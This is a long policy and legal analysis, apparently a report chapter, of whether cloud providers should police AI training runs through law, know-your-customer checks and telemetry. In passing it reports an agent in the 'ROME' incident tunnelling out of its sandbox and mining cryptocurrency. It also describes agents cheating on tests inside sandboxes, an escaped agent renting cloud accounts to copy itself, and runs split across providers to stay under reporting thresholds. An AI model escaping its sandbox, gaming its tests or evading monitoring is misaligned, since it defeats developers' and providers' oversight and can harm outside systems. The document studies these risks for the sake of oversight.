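### Infrastructure companies as judges

The third argument comes from disputes about online speech. In December 2022, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, and a coalition of 56 rights organizations launched the *Protect the Stack* campaign. The "stack" is the set of services that websites depend on, including internet access providers, domain name registrars, payment processors and hosting companies such as AWS. The signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Chaos Computer Club and the Tor Project, argue that, with rare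 exceptions, companies in the stack should not police content, either voluntarily or because a government demands it.

Part of their argument is that Twitter can block one tweet, while AWS can only deny service to a whole site or account. Infrastructure companies also often have no relationship with the people affected, so they cannot easily warn those people or hear their appeals. And because rules differ between countries, a company that starts policing may end up applying the strictest country's rules everywhere.

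The coalition also warns that once a company has a way of cutting people off, others will demand to use it. After Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks, withdrew its services from a neo-Nazi site, it reported a dramatic increase in requests from authoritarian regimes to drop human rights organizations. Similarly, if a cloud provider can halt dangerous training runs, a government may ask it to halt one because the model will answer questions about a massacre.

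Public pressure can have a similar effect. In 2022, activists campaigned for Cloudflare to drop KiwiFarms, a forum notorious for harassment. Cloudflare refused, but removed the site 48 hours later. EFF wrote that it "would shed no tears" over KiwiFarms but still objected to infrastructure companies deciding who can speak online.

These objections apply less clearly to training runs. An agent that probes a bank's network isn't expressing an opinion, and providers have blocked spam and attack traffic for decades without much complaint about censorship. They can also act more precisely than the coalition's account suggests, for example by blocking one connection or switching off one machine. And they can warn the developer, who has a contract with them and a contact address, unlike an anonymous reader of somebody else's website.

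The argument gets stronger when a provider judges the purpose of a run. To decide that a developer is training a harmful model, the provider must judge what the model will say or do, which is much closer to policing content. A wrong decision would also hurt some developers far more than others. EFF accepts that whether a service counts as infrastructure can change over time and can depend on the resources of the person cut off. By that standard, a cloud provider is infrastructure for a startup that can't find chips elsewhere, but perhaps not for a large laboratory with several suppliers.

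### What US law lets a provider look at, and tell

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of electronic communications, and it defines communications broadly enough to cover data passing between two machines. "Contents" means the substance or meaning of a message. Addresses and other routing information generally come under a separate statute on pen registers, which are devices that record who contacts whom. That statute lets providers collect this information to run their service, protect their property, or protect users from abuse.

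Two exceptions matter most for the contents of messages. One allows a provider's staff to intercept messages when necessary to provide the service or to protect the provider's "rights or property". Courts worked out its limits in the 1960s and 1970s, in cases about telephone companies that monitored callers who were cheating on long-distance charges. The companies could monitor as much as they needed to deal with the fraud, but they could not tape everything. An agent that attacks the provider's own network fits this exception well. An agent that attacks an unrelated hospital is a harder case because the property in danger belongs to the hospital, although the provider could argue that the attack threatens its own network's reputation.

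The other exception is consent. One party to a communication can usually agree to its interception, so a developer that accepts monitoring in its contract removes most of the legal difficulty, though a court may want more than a vague clause in the terms of service. A developer that signs up for a managed firewall, as the ROME team did, has more or less requested monitoring.

The other main federal law is the Stored Communications Act, which EFF describes as a 1986 law that restricts how providers disclose the content of communications. The Act does little to stop a provider from looking at what it stores, because the ban on unauthorized access exempts access that the provider authorizes. But a company that serves the public may not disclose the contents of customers' communications to outsiders, or give customer records to the government, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include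 consent, legal process, protecting the provider's rights or property, and emergencies in which someone could die or suffer serious injury. The emergency exception does not cover an agent secretly mining cryptocurrency, though it might cover one operating uncontrolled in a hospital's network.

Under the act, a provider needs one of these exceptions to give a government agency records that don't reveal contents, but it may give them to a private body without one. Sharing data with independent monitors, as Bollinger and colleagues propose, would therefore be easier under the act than voluntarily reporting to a government agency. The provider would still have to honor its contract with the developer.

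### When the government requires the search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, restricts the government, not private companies, so a provider that inspects a customer's files on its own initiative doesn't violate it. The amendment does apply when the provider acts as an instrument of the government.

The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railroads to test workers for drugs after serious accidents and permitted tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests, and wanted a share of the results. The Court still upheld the rules because of the special need for safety on the railroads.

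A law that required cloud providers to look inside training runs would very probably count as a government search under *Skinner*. It could still be upheld, as the railroad rules in that case were, though opponents sometimes talk as if it couldn't. A court would have to decide how intrusive the searches were and whether the danger from AI training justified conducting them without a warrant. A requirement to keep billing records and chip counts would be easier to defend, because customers generally have a weaker privacy claim over a provider's business records than over their own stored files.

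Congress has already avoided this problem in its law on child sexual abuse material, which requires providers to report material they know about but expressly says they don't have to search for it. Heim and colleagues mention laws that oblige compute providers to "detect and report" such material, but the United States requires only the reporting. Lawmakers could write the same rule for agents that attack outside systems, and it would probably avoid the *Skinner* problem. The rule's obvious weakness is that a provider that never looks for attacks will have none to report.

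### European limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a developer trains on personal data in the cloud, the developer is normally the controller and the provider is the processor. The provider may then use the data only on the developer's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If the provider reads the data to judge whether the run is safe, it is deciding for itself why to use the data, so it would count as a controller for that use and need its own legal basis.

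The regulation is less strict about network security. Its preamble lists keeping networks secure as a legitimate interest that can justify using personal data as far as strictly necessary, including to stop unauthorized access and denial-of-service attacks. This should cover a firewall that logs IP addresses, but probably not a team of analysts reading training conversations.

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. The act treats cloud computing as a type of hosting, so cloud providers can rely on Article 8 for customers' stored files. Renting out chips for a training run is less clearly hosting, because the customer is mainly buying processing rather than storage.

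Article 8 applies to general duties imposed by governments. It leaves providers free to monitor voluntarily, and the preamble allows monitoring duties in specific cases. Hosting companies must also notify the authorities if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. As in the United States, this duty depends on what the company already knows.

### Would a provider be safer not knowing?

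If knowing about a customer's wrongdoing makes a provider liable for it, a sensible legal department will advise against looking. American internet companies worried about this for years, and the case of Cox Communications shows why.

Cox sells internet access to millions of homes. Music companies led by Sony hired a detection firm that sent Cox notices about subscribers who appeared to be sharing songs illegally, 163,148 of them over two years according to an unofficial summary of *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but upheld Cox's liability for contributing to the infringement. The court reasoned that a company is liable if it supplies a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe, so each notice Cox received weakened its position.

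On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed by a vote of 9–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Under the new test, as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains, a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion refused to hold Cox liable "merely for failing to terminate Internet service to infringing accounts" (quoted in Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026). Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but not the reasoning. The majority also seems to have rejected an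 older standard, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough (Ochoa, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, 2026).

The Court had ruled similarly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism. They said the companies knew the group was using their services and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because the companies had not consciously and culpably participated in the attack.

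Neither case is about AI, and each concerns a particular body of law. But together they make it unlikely that a US cloud provider would become an accomplice to an agent's attack just because its firewall logs showed the attack and it kept the account open. Before March 2026, providers had much better reason to fear that monitoring customers' runs would make them liable.

The decisions only partly help those who want providers to police training runs. If a provider faces little risk when it sees an attack and does nothing, it has one less reason to avoid looking for attacks. But the decisions don't give it a reason to look, and the law gives it little reason to act on what it sees.

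Policing training runs still carries some legal risk. Under general US tort principles, a company that takes on protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly, for example if people relied on the protection. A provider that advertises a service for catching runaway agents may therefore face more liability than one that promises nothing, which may be part of why acceptable use policies reserve a right to investigate without accepting a duty to do so. In the EU, the Digital Services Act says that voluntary investigations in good faith don't by themselves forfeit a hosting company's protection from liability, but the company can lose that protection if it learns of illegal activity and doesn't act quickly.

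### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli Ministry of Defense shows how much a provider can learn without opening a customer's files. In May 2025, after employees and the public complained about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that a first review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. For the review, the company had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and brought in an outside firm.

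On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. The company opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had cut off certain services to the unit. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he stressed that Microsoft had never accessed the customer's content. The reviewers used financial statements, internal documents, emails and other business records. These records supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

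People who want providers to stay out of customers' data can take some comfort that Microsoft enforced a rule against a powerful customer and kept its privacy promise. The measure was also fairly precise. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company disabled specified subscriptions and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate. Its other business with the ministry continued.

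But the privacy promise also made misuse harder for Microsoft to detect. The company missed the problem in its first review and began the second only because journalists had sources it lacked. Smith acknowledged that those sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its commitments to customers. The Decoder notes that even the completed investigation never examined the contents of the military data. Microsoft could see heavy storage use in its records, but someone outside had to explain what the storage was for.

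The cutoff also came late, as Smith announced it fifty days after the article. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces *Guardian* reporting that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the *Guardian*'s request for comment.

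EFF complicates the neutrality argument because it is a leading defender of neutral infrastructure, yet it wants providers to act against some customers. It had signed *Protect the Stack*, but it called the cutoff a positive step and pressed Google and Amazon to explain how they were keeping their own human rights promises. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since the campaign allows rare exceptions and the cutoff involved stored surveillance recordings rather than a website someone wants to publish.

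For AI training, the closest parallel is a developer that deliberately trains something harmful. Business records might show that a customer had bought a suspicious combination of services, and a whistleblower might explain why. But if an agent misbehaves without its developer's knowledge, no one inside the company could report it in advance, and a 50-day review would be too slow to stop a connection that does its damage in minutes.

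Microsoft's later reforms also avoid customer content. They include closer review of national-security contracts before signing and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. These could help a provider spot a bad customer but would not detect an AI agent behaving dangerously during training.

### Auditing the developer instead

The main alternative to checks by the provider is an audit by an outside firm that the developer lets in. The auditor can read the task prompts, scoring rules and logs under a confidentiality agreement, and can ask engineers what they intended. This addresses much of the concern about privacy and competence, because the developer consents to the inspection and the auditor sees what it needs.

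Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) made a commitment of this kind on September 29, 2026, when they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the findings. The accord also suggests that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. A machine-written summary attached to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists protections against unintended system access among the accord's subjects. Such protections would be directly relevant to an agent that tunnels out of its sandbox.

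The original text had no timetable, but in December the companies agreed on the dates given in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

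Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

Critics doubt that the auditors will be independent enough. The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter requirements. Robin Jia, a computer scientist quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, is skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing.

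Timing is a more basic limit. An auditor who visits every few months could have tested whether the ROME sandboxes blocked outbound traffic, and might have prevented the incident. The auditor could also examine the scoring rules for weaknesses an agent might exploit, which a cloud provider ordinarily can't do. But the auditor would not have been watching early in the morning when the agent opened its tunnel. Audits therefore can't replace firewall alerts, though an auditor could reasonably check that the developer receives its provider's alerts and follows up on them.

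The accord also covers only six companies, all of them large. A small team that rents a cluster by the week has made no promises to the White House and may never hire an auditor. Its cloud provider could be the only outside company that can see any of the run.

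## The middle position: know the customer, do not watch the run

A cloud provider can find out who a customer is and how many chips the customer rents without learning anything about what happens inside the customer's sandboxes. Some people think a provider should know little more than that. It would verify identities, keep records of large-scale use and report certain customers to the government, but never read any customer's code, tasks or trajectories.

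The idea comes from banking, where it is called know-your-customer, or KYC. Governments have tried several times to write it into law for cloud computing. Their main worries have been foreign hackers and China's access to advanced chips, so the rules are not very well suited to runaway agents.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023) worked out the idea in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Chinese companies could rent chips they could not legally buy, and the US government had no systematic way of knowing who was training the most capable models. Egan and Heim wanted one set of duties to fix both problems. Under their scheme, a provider is mainly a record keeper and a verifier, two of the four roles that Heim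 and colleagues described a year later.

The scheme covers companies that rent out enough computing power to train a frontier model, such as AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Egan and Heim allow for extending it to companies that train on their own chips. Without that extension, nobody would check a developer like Google, which owns its data centers.

A customer comes under the scheme when its total computing passes a threshold. Egan and Heim suggest starting at about the amount that went into models like GPT-4, and reviewing the figure regularly as training methods improve. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the total:

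operations = chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × utilization.

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that the customer's software actually achieves, and a bill doesn't show it. Suppose that a developer rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, so the total cannot exceed

1,000 × (2.6 × 10^6) × 10^15 = 2.6 × 10^24 operations,

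and at a utilization of 40 percent it is about 10^24. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25, so this developer is well short of the threshold however good its software is.

Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches, say, 50 and 80 percent of the compute threshold. The provider would do its checks before the customer reached the threshold and cut off anyone who crossed it without completing them. They expect few surprises, because a customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team. A customer's total compute use will tend to overstate the size of a model, since developers also pay for experiments. Egan and Heim think the total could be two to four times what the training itself required.

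The checks resemble those for opening a corporate bank account. The customer supplies proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and senior managers. It also gives the names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider checks this information against government registries and asks for a general statement of what the computing is for. If the customer is subletting the machines, the provider also looks into who the subtenants are.

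After that, the provider keeps watching, but only at a high level. It might notice that a customer has bought far more computing power than its stated project needs, or that a customer who promised to serve a finished model to users seems to be training a new one. It also records which customers it served above the threshold and which it refused, partly to help with later investigations.

Among customers who cross the threshold, the provider reports to the government only those who match a "high-risk" profile that the government defines. The profile might include companies on US sanctions lists or on the Entity List (foreign parties that need a license to receive US technology), companies whose boards have strong ties to a country of concern, and companies with unclear funding. It might also include anyone asking for much more computing power than the best current models need.

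The middle position gives the government a larger role than the phrase "know your customer" suggests. Egan and Heim propose a new unit in the Commerce Department to set the threshold with industry, issue guidance, carry out spot checks and penalize providers who break the rules. The unit could also order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer who violates the scheme. The middle position therefore includes suspension, but a public authority makes the decision, based on the customer's status or paperwork.

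Egan and Heim argue that none of this requires access to code or data, and they are largely right. They also concede that a provider will often struggle to verify what a customer says it is doing. Training a model and serving one to many users both take a lot of computing, and total chip-hours don't distinguish them. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster and how its chips are networked, which the provider knows from the order. That would help the provider tell training from serving, but it would still learn very little about whether the training was dangerous.

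### What the comparison with banks leaves out

US law requires banks to identify their customers, assess how risky they are, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury. Egan and Heim draw discouraging lessons from the history of these rules. Banks largely neglected their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Compliance cost an estimated $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022. The thresholds in the rules are also still disputed. FinCEN recently dropped a six-year-old plan to lower the amount at which institutions must collect identifying details for cross-border transactions, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

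Bank customers learned to split their money into deposits just below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. A developer could similarly split a training run among cloud providers. If the threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations, three providers sharing a run of that size equally would each see about 6.7 × 10^24, below even the 50 percent warning.

Egan and Heim offer two answers to the problem of runs split across providers. First, developers prefer a single cluster with fast internal connections, so splitting a run is inefficient. Second, providers could compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two lists have in common, though antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. The first answer is weaker for agents than it was for the models of 2023, because rollouts, which make up most of the cost, can run on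 scattered machines. A developer could put the rollouts with one provider and the weight updates with another for ordinary reasons, and neither provider would see the full size of the run.

The bigger problem with the analogy is that banks can see what they are supposed to police. Money laundering consists of transfers, and a bank has the amount, date and parties for each one. A provider that knows only the customer's name and chip-hours has no comparable record of what an agent did. Cloud KYC includes customer identification like a bank's but leaves out most of the transaction monitoring that lets a bank notice when a respectable customer starts behaving oddly.

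Money also moves only as its owner arranges, so a bank that knows a customer's business well has a fair idea of what to expect from the account. Knowing a developer's business is much less help to a provider in predicting what the agent will do, because the developer may not know either.

The comparison with banks is too pessimistic in one respect. Banks must check millions of people, while the original threshold would have caught only a handful of models, so providers could check each customer thoroughly. But banks have help from the Egmont Group, which connects 166 national financial intelligence units, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that nothing similar exists for AI. They also hoped that a new US register of companies' true owners, due to start in 2024, would make shell companies easier to spot, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting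 to the register.

### A patchwork of American rules

US officials have tried to regulate access to rented computers under two bodies of law, one on cyberattacks and the other on exports.

| Measure | What it means for providers | Where it stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | Commerce is to require identity checks on foreign customers | Survived the 2025 revocation of Biden's AI order, but binds providers only through a Commerce rule |
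| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Commerce is to require reports on foreign customers training large models | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce's proposed rule (January 2024) | Would carry out both orders | Still a proposal in March 2025; imposes no duties as a proposal |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Identity checks, records and the ability to shut a customer down | Vetoed September 2024 |
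| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Ask some customers whether they will export the trained model | Never enforced; formally rescinded November 2026 |
| Commerce's guidance on AI training (May 2025) | A license may be necessary for knowingly supporting certain foreign military uses | Interprets existing export controls; the 2026 rule goes further |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | A license for large-scale service to companies based in China and some other countries | In force since November 19, 2026; comments open until January 19, 2027 |

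President Trump signed the first order on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed the Commerce Department to make US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing, storage and networking) verify the identity of foreign account holders (Arnold & Porter, 2024). The order was a response to hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved on before investigators could find out who they were. It was therefore meant largely to make attacks traceable afterwards, and traceability is also the best argument for applying KYC to agents.

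President Biden's order of October 2023 extended the identity rules to foreign resellers and added a reporting requirement for AI. It directed Commerce to require US providers to report whenever a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, Commerce proposed rules to carry out both orders.

Under the proposal, each provider would have a written program for identifying foreign customers and certify it to Commerce every year, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. Providers would also be responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance. Commerce could require providers to restrict or close accounts that foreign hackers were using.

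The duty to report training depended on what the provider knew. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* points out that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from willful blindness. A provider renting 10,000 advanced chips to a foreign AI company would have struggled to claim that it didn't know their purpose. But Commerce hadn't yet set the technical limits that would determine which models counted, and the definition might have captured every sufficiently large model, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce also asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*).

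Cloud companies and their trade groups objected that providers often can't see what a customer is training, that hackers would use stolen or invented identities, and that honest foreign customers would switch to non-American providers. The first objection is the most relevant here because a rule that requires reports on a certain kind of training pushes a cautious provider to investigate its customers' workloads, which the middle position is supposed to avoid. A threshold based only on chip-hours would have addressed that objection fairly well.

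The 2024 notice imposed no immediate obligations, according to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024), and the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which removed the presidential instruction behind the reports on AI training. Trump's own order on identity checks still stood, so Commerce still had a mandate to finish that less ambitious half of the rule.

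### California's shutdown clause

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have put similar duties on operators of large computing clusters that California could regulate. The duties would have applied when a customer rented enough computing to train a "covered model", initially defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Foreign and American customers would have faced the same checks.

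The operator would have had to verify the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would also have had to record the IP addresses the customer used to log in or administer the machines, with dates and times, and keep records of its checks for seven years in case the state attorney general wanted them.

The bill then went beyond KYC by requiring operators to build the capability to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. It did not require them to watch for danger, or specify what an agent would have to do before they should use that capability. The developer, a court or the operator itself might have made the decision to shut down. This division is sensible if one trusts others to raise the alarm, since a provider that has never practiced stopping a large cluster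 may do it badly in an emergency.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. California's later Senate Bill 53 imposes no equivalent duties on cluster operators.

### From asking about models to licensing data centers

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up worldwide export licensing for advanced chips and controlled the export of some models' weights. A US provider risked aiding a violation if it let a foreign customer train a model and take the weights abroad. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) therefore advised providers to ask foreign customers whether they planned to export the models they trained. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it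 would not enforce the rule.

At the same time, Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued guidance on AI training under its existing powers. Exporters might need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew it would use them to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. An American who knowingly supported such training might need a license too. The license requirement depended on the model's purpose, which is one of the hardest things for a provider to establish.

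Commerce began using KYC as a condition for chip sales in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Applicants had to describe the recipient's KYC procedures for preventing unauthorized remote use and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A Chinese data center buying these chips therefore had to show how it would keep military users from renting them.

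None of this closed the gap that Egan and Heim had identified. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces it to January 2009, when the bureau advised that export controls did not apply to providing computing power over a network, a position it reaffirmed in 2014. So a company in Shanghai could rent chips in Kuala Lumpur that it could not import.

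The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the gap by regulating chips according to how the data center will use them. A supplier needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country, meaning one under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Commerce reviews applications case by case.

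"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

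Operators must add together the capacity of data centers that are networked to work as one. This threshold measures the computing capacity available to a customer, while Egan and Heim's measures the total computing the customer uses. At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would take about two years to perform as many operations as it took to train GPT-4, so the rule can apply to customers well below the frontier.

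The duties continue after the original sale. If a data center later starts serving covered customers above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a license. Data centers already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Chip exporters and data centers must also investigate direct and indirect ownership, because a company registered in Singapore may have a parent in Beijing. A separate part of the rule requires licenses for chip exports to Singapore and four other countries, but exempts US-based companies that file monthly reports (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

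The 2026 rule is KYC with real consequences, but it differs considerably from what Egan and Heim recommended. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to the cloud and wanted to restrict large-scale service only for companies on the Entity List until KYC showed who else was risky. They also thought cloud access had an advantage over chip sales, because a provider can cut off a dangerous customer but nobody can recall an exported chip. The 2026 rule restricts customers by where they are headquartered, so it does nothing about a reckless developer in California.

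It also shows how hard it is to regulate customers without asking what they run. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. To use the exemption, a data center has to know that its Chinese customer is running a recommender system and not training a language model. The customer can declare this, but a provider that wants to verify the declaration has to examine the workload.

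### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, but places the duty on the developer. A company whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission. The Act does not require the company's cloud provider to file its own report to check against the developer's notification. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires cloud providers to manage risks to their own services and report significant incidents. The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends similar security duties to data centers. These cybersecurity measures could alert the authorities to a serious attack, but they don't require providers to verify who is renting chips.

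China's law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires cloud customers to give their real identities. It applies to small accounts as well as large ones, so its coverage is broader than that of any rule the United States has adopted. The law is meant to catch fraudsters, and it did nothing to prevent the ROME incident, because Alibaba Cloud already knew who was renting the machines.

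### Whom the checks would stop

KYC works best against developers who are already known to be dangerous and are deliberately training something harmful. A provider can refuse a sanctioned company or a customer whose owner has a conviction for hacking. It can also ask a customer with no visible source of income why it needs 5,000 chips. Even if the customer lies, the provider has a record of the answer, which may help a prosecutor later.

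A first-time offender with a properly registered company will pass the customer checks. Someone using a good false identity may pass too, as providers know well from cryptocurrency mining. The checks also apply only above a computing threshold. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialized models that could assist with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks need little computing, and they leave those models to other safeguards. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would bring in thousands of universities and small companies.

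Knowing the customer's identity does not help a provider catch an agent that cheats on its tests inside the sandbox. Egan and Heim suggest that if safe development practices become mandatory, providers could ask customers to confirm that they comply. But a developer that hasn't noticed the cheating would confirm this in good faith.

The remaining case is an agent that acts outside its sandbox without its developer's knowledge. An identity check can't prevent this because it checks the developer rather than the agent, which can open a tunnel even when every document about the developer is accurate. ROME was also far too small to reach Egan and Heim's threshold.

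Identity checks might restrain an AI agent directly in one case. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI system that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They argue that providers should make sure that whoever rents the machines is a legitimate legal entity. Otherwise, an escaped agent with some cryptocurrency might open a cloud account as a person would. But it could rent a few machines without coming near a frontier threshold, so this protection would require basic checks on all accounts. Egan and Heim suggest combining light checks for everyone, under the 2021 order, with thorough ones for the largest customers, though an agent that hijacked an existing customer's account would get around both.

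Supporters of KYC can reply that it helps stop an attack already under way, even though they never promised it would prevent every incident. When an agent attacks a hospital, the hospital has an IP address and a time, and somebody needs to use those to identify a person who can stop the run. This is a good reply, especially for small customers, because the provider has nobody to call if an account was opened with a prepaid card and a throwaway email address. Resellers make the right person harder to identify, because the company on the provider's books may not be the one training the agent. Checks on subtenants would help.

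The records in these proposals don't quite suit a runaway agent, though. To trace the attack, the provider needs logs showing which machine made the outgoing connection. SB 1047 would have preserved the IP addresses customers logged in from, which help find a human hacker but don't show where an agent went. A list of directors and their home addresses is more useful for sanctions screening than in an emergency. The provider would do better to ask each customer for the phone number of an engineer who is on call at night and has the authority to halt training. That would cost much less than verifying beneficial owners, and a provider could require it by contract now.

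## How much of a training run a provider can see

A provider that has the night engineer's phone number still needs a reason to call. The three positions differ first on whether the provider's own machines and network can give it one, which is largely a question of fact. Providers publish fairly detailed descriptions of their abuse detectors, and between June and November 2026 four studies measured how much an outsider can learn about the work on an AI chip without reading any code.

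### From the bill to the code

Telemetry, the measurements a provider collects about its machines and network, varies in detail. Some of it shows little more than a bill would, and some comes close to showing what the agent is doing.

| Layer | What it reveals | Does the provider have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Always |
| Traffic records | Addresses, ports, times and volumes of connections | It can produce them, but analysis is usually a service the customer switches on |
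| Domain lookups | Names of the sites a machine tries to reach | If the machine uses the provider's lookup service |
| Power and internal network use | How hard the machines work and how they exchange data | Usually, for maintenance |
| Chip counters | Load, memory use, temperature and power of each chip | Some providers do |
| Memory scans | Programs running inside a virtual machine | If the customer has the service |
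| Code, tasks and logs | What the developer asked for and what the agent did | Ordinarily not |

Customers can hardly falsify billing records, as Heim and colleagues point out, and these records are enough to tell a hobbyist from a frontier laboratory. But the bill is the same whether an agent uses all its chips for its assigned work or diverts half of them to mining cryptocurrency.

Traffic records are more useful. They list which machines connected to each other and for how long, but not what they sent. A reverse tunnel like the ROME agent's would appear as a connection to one outside address with data moving in both directions, and an engineer's remote login would look much the same.

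Domain lookups add names to the addresses. Before a machine connects to a named site, it asks a server called a resolver for the site's numerical address. The name is often more informative than the address, because one address can host thousands of unrelated sites.

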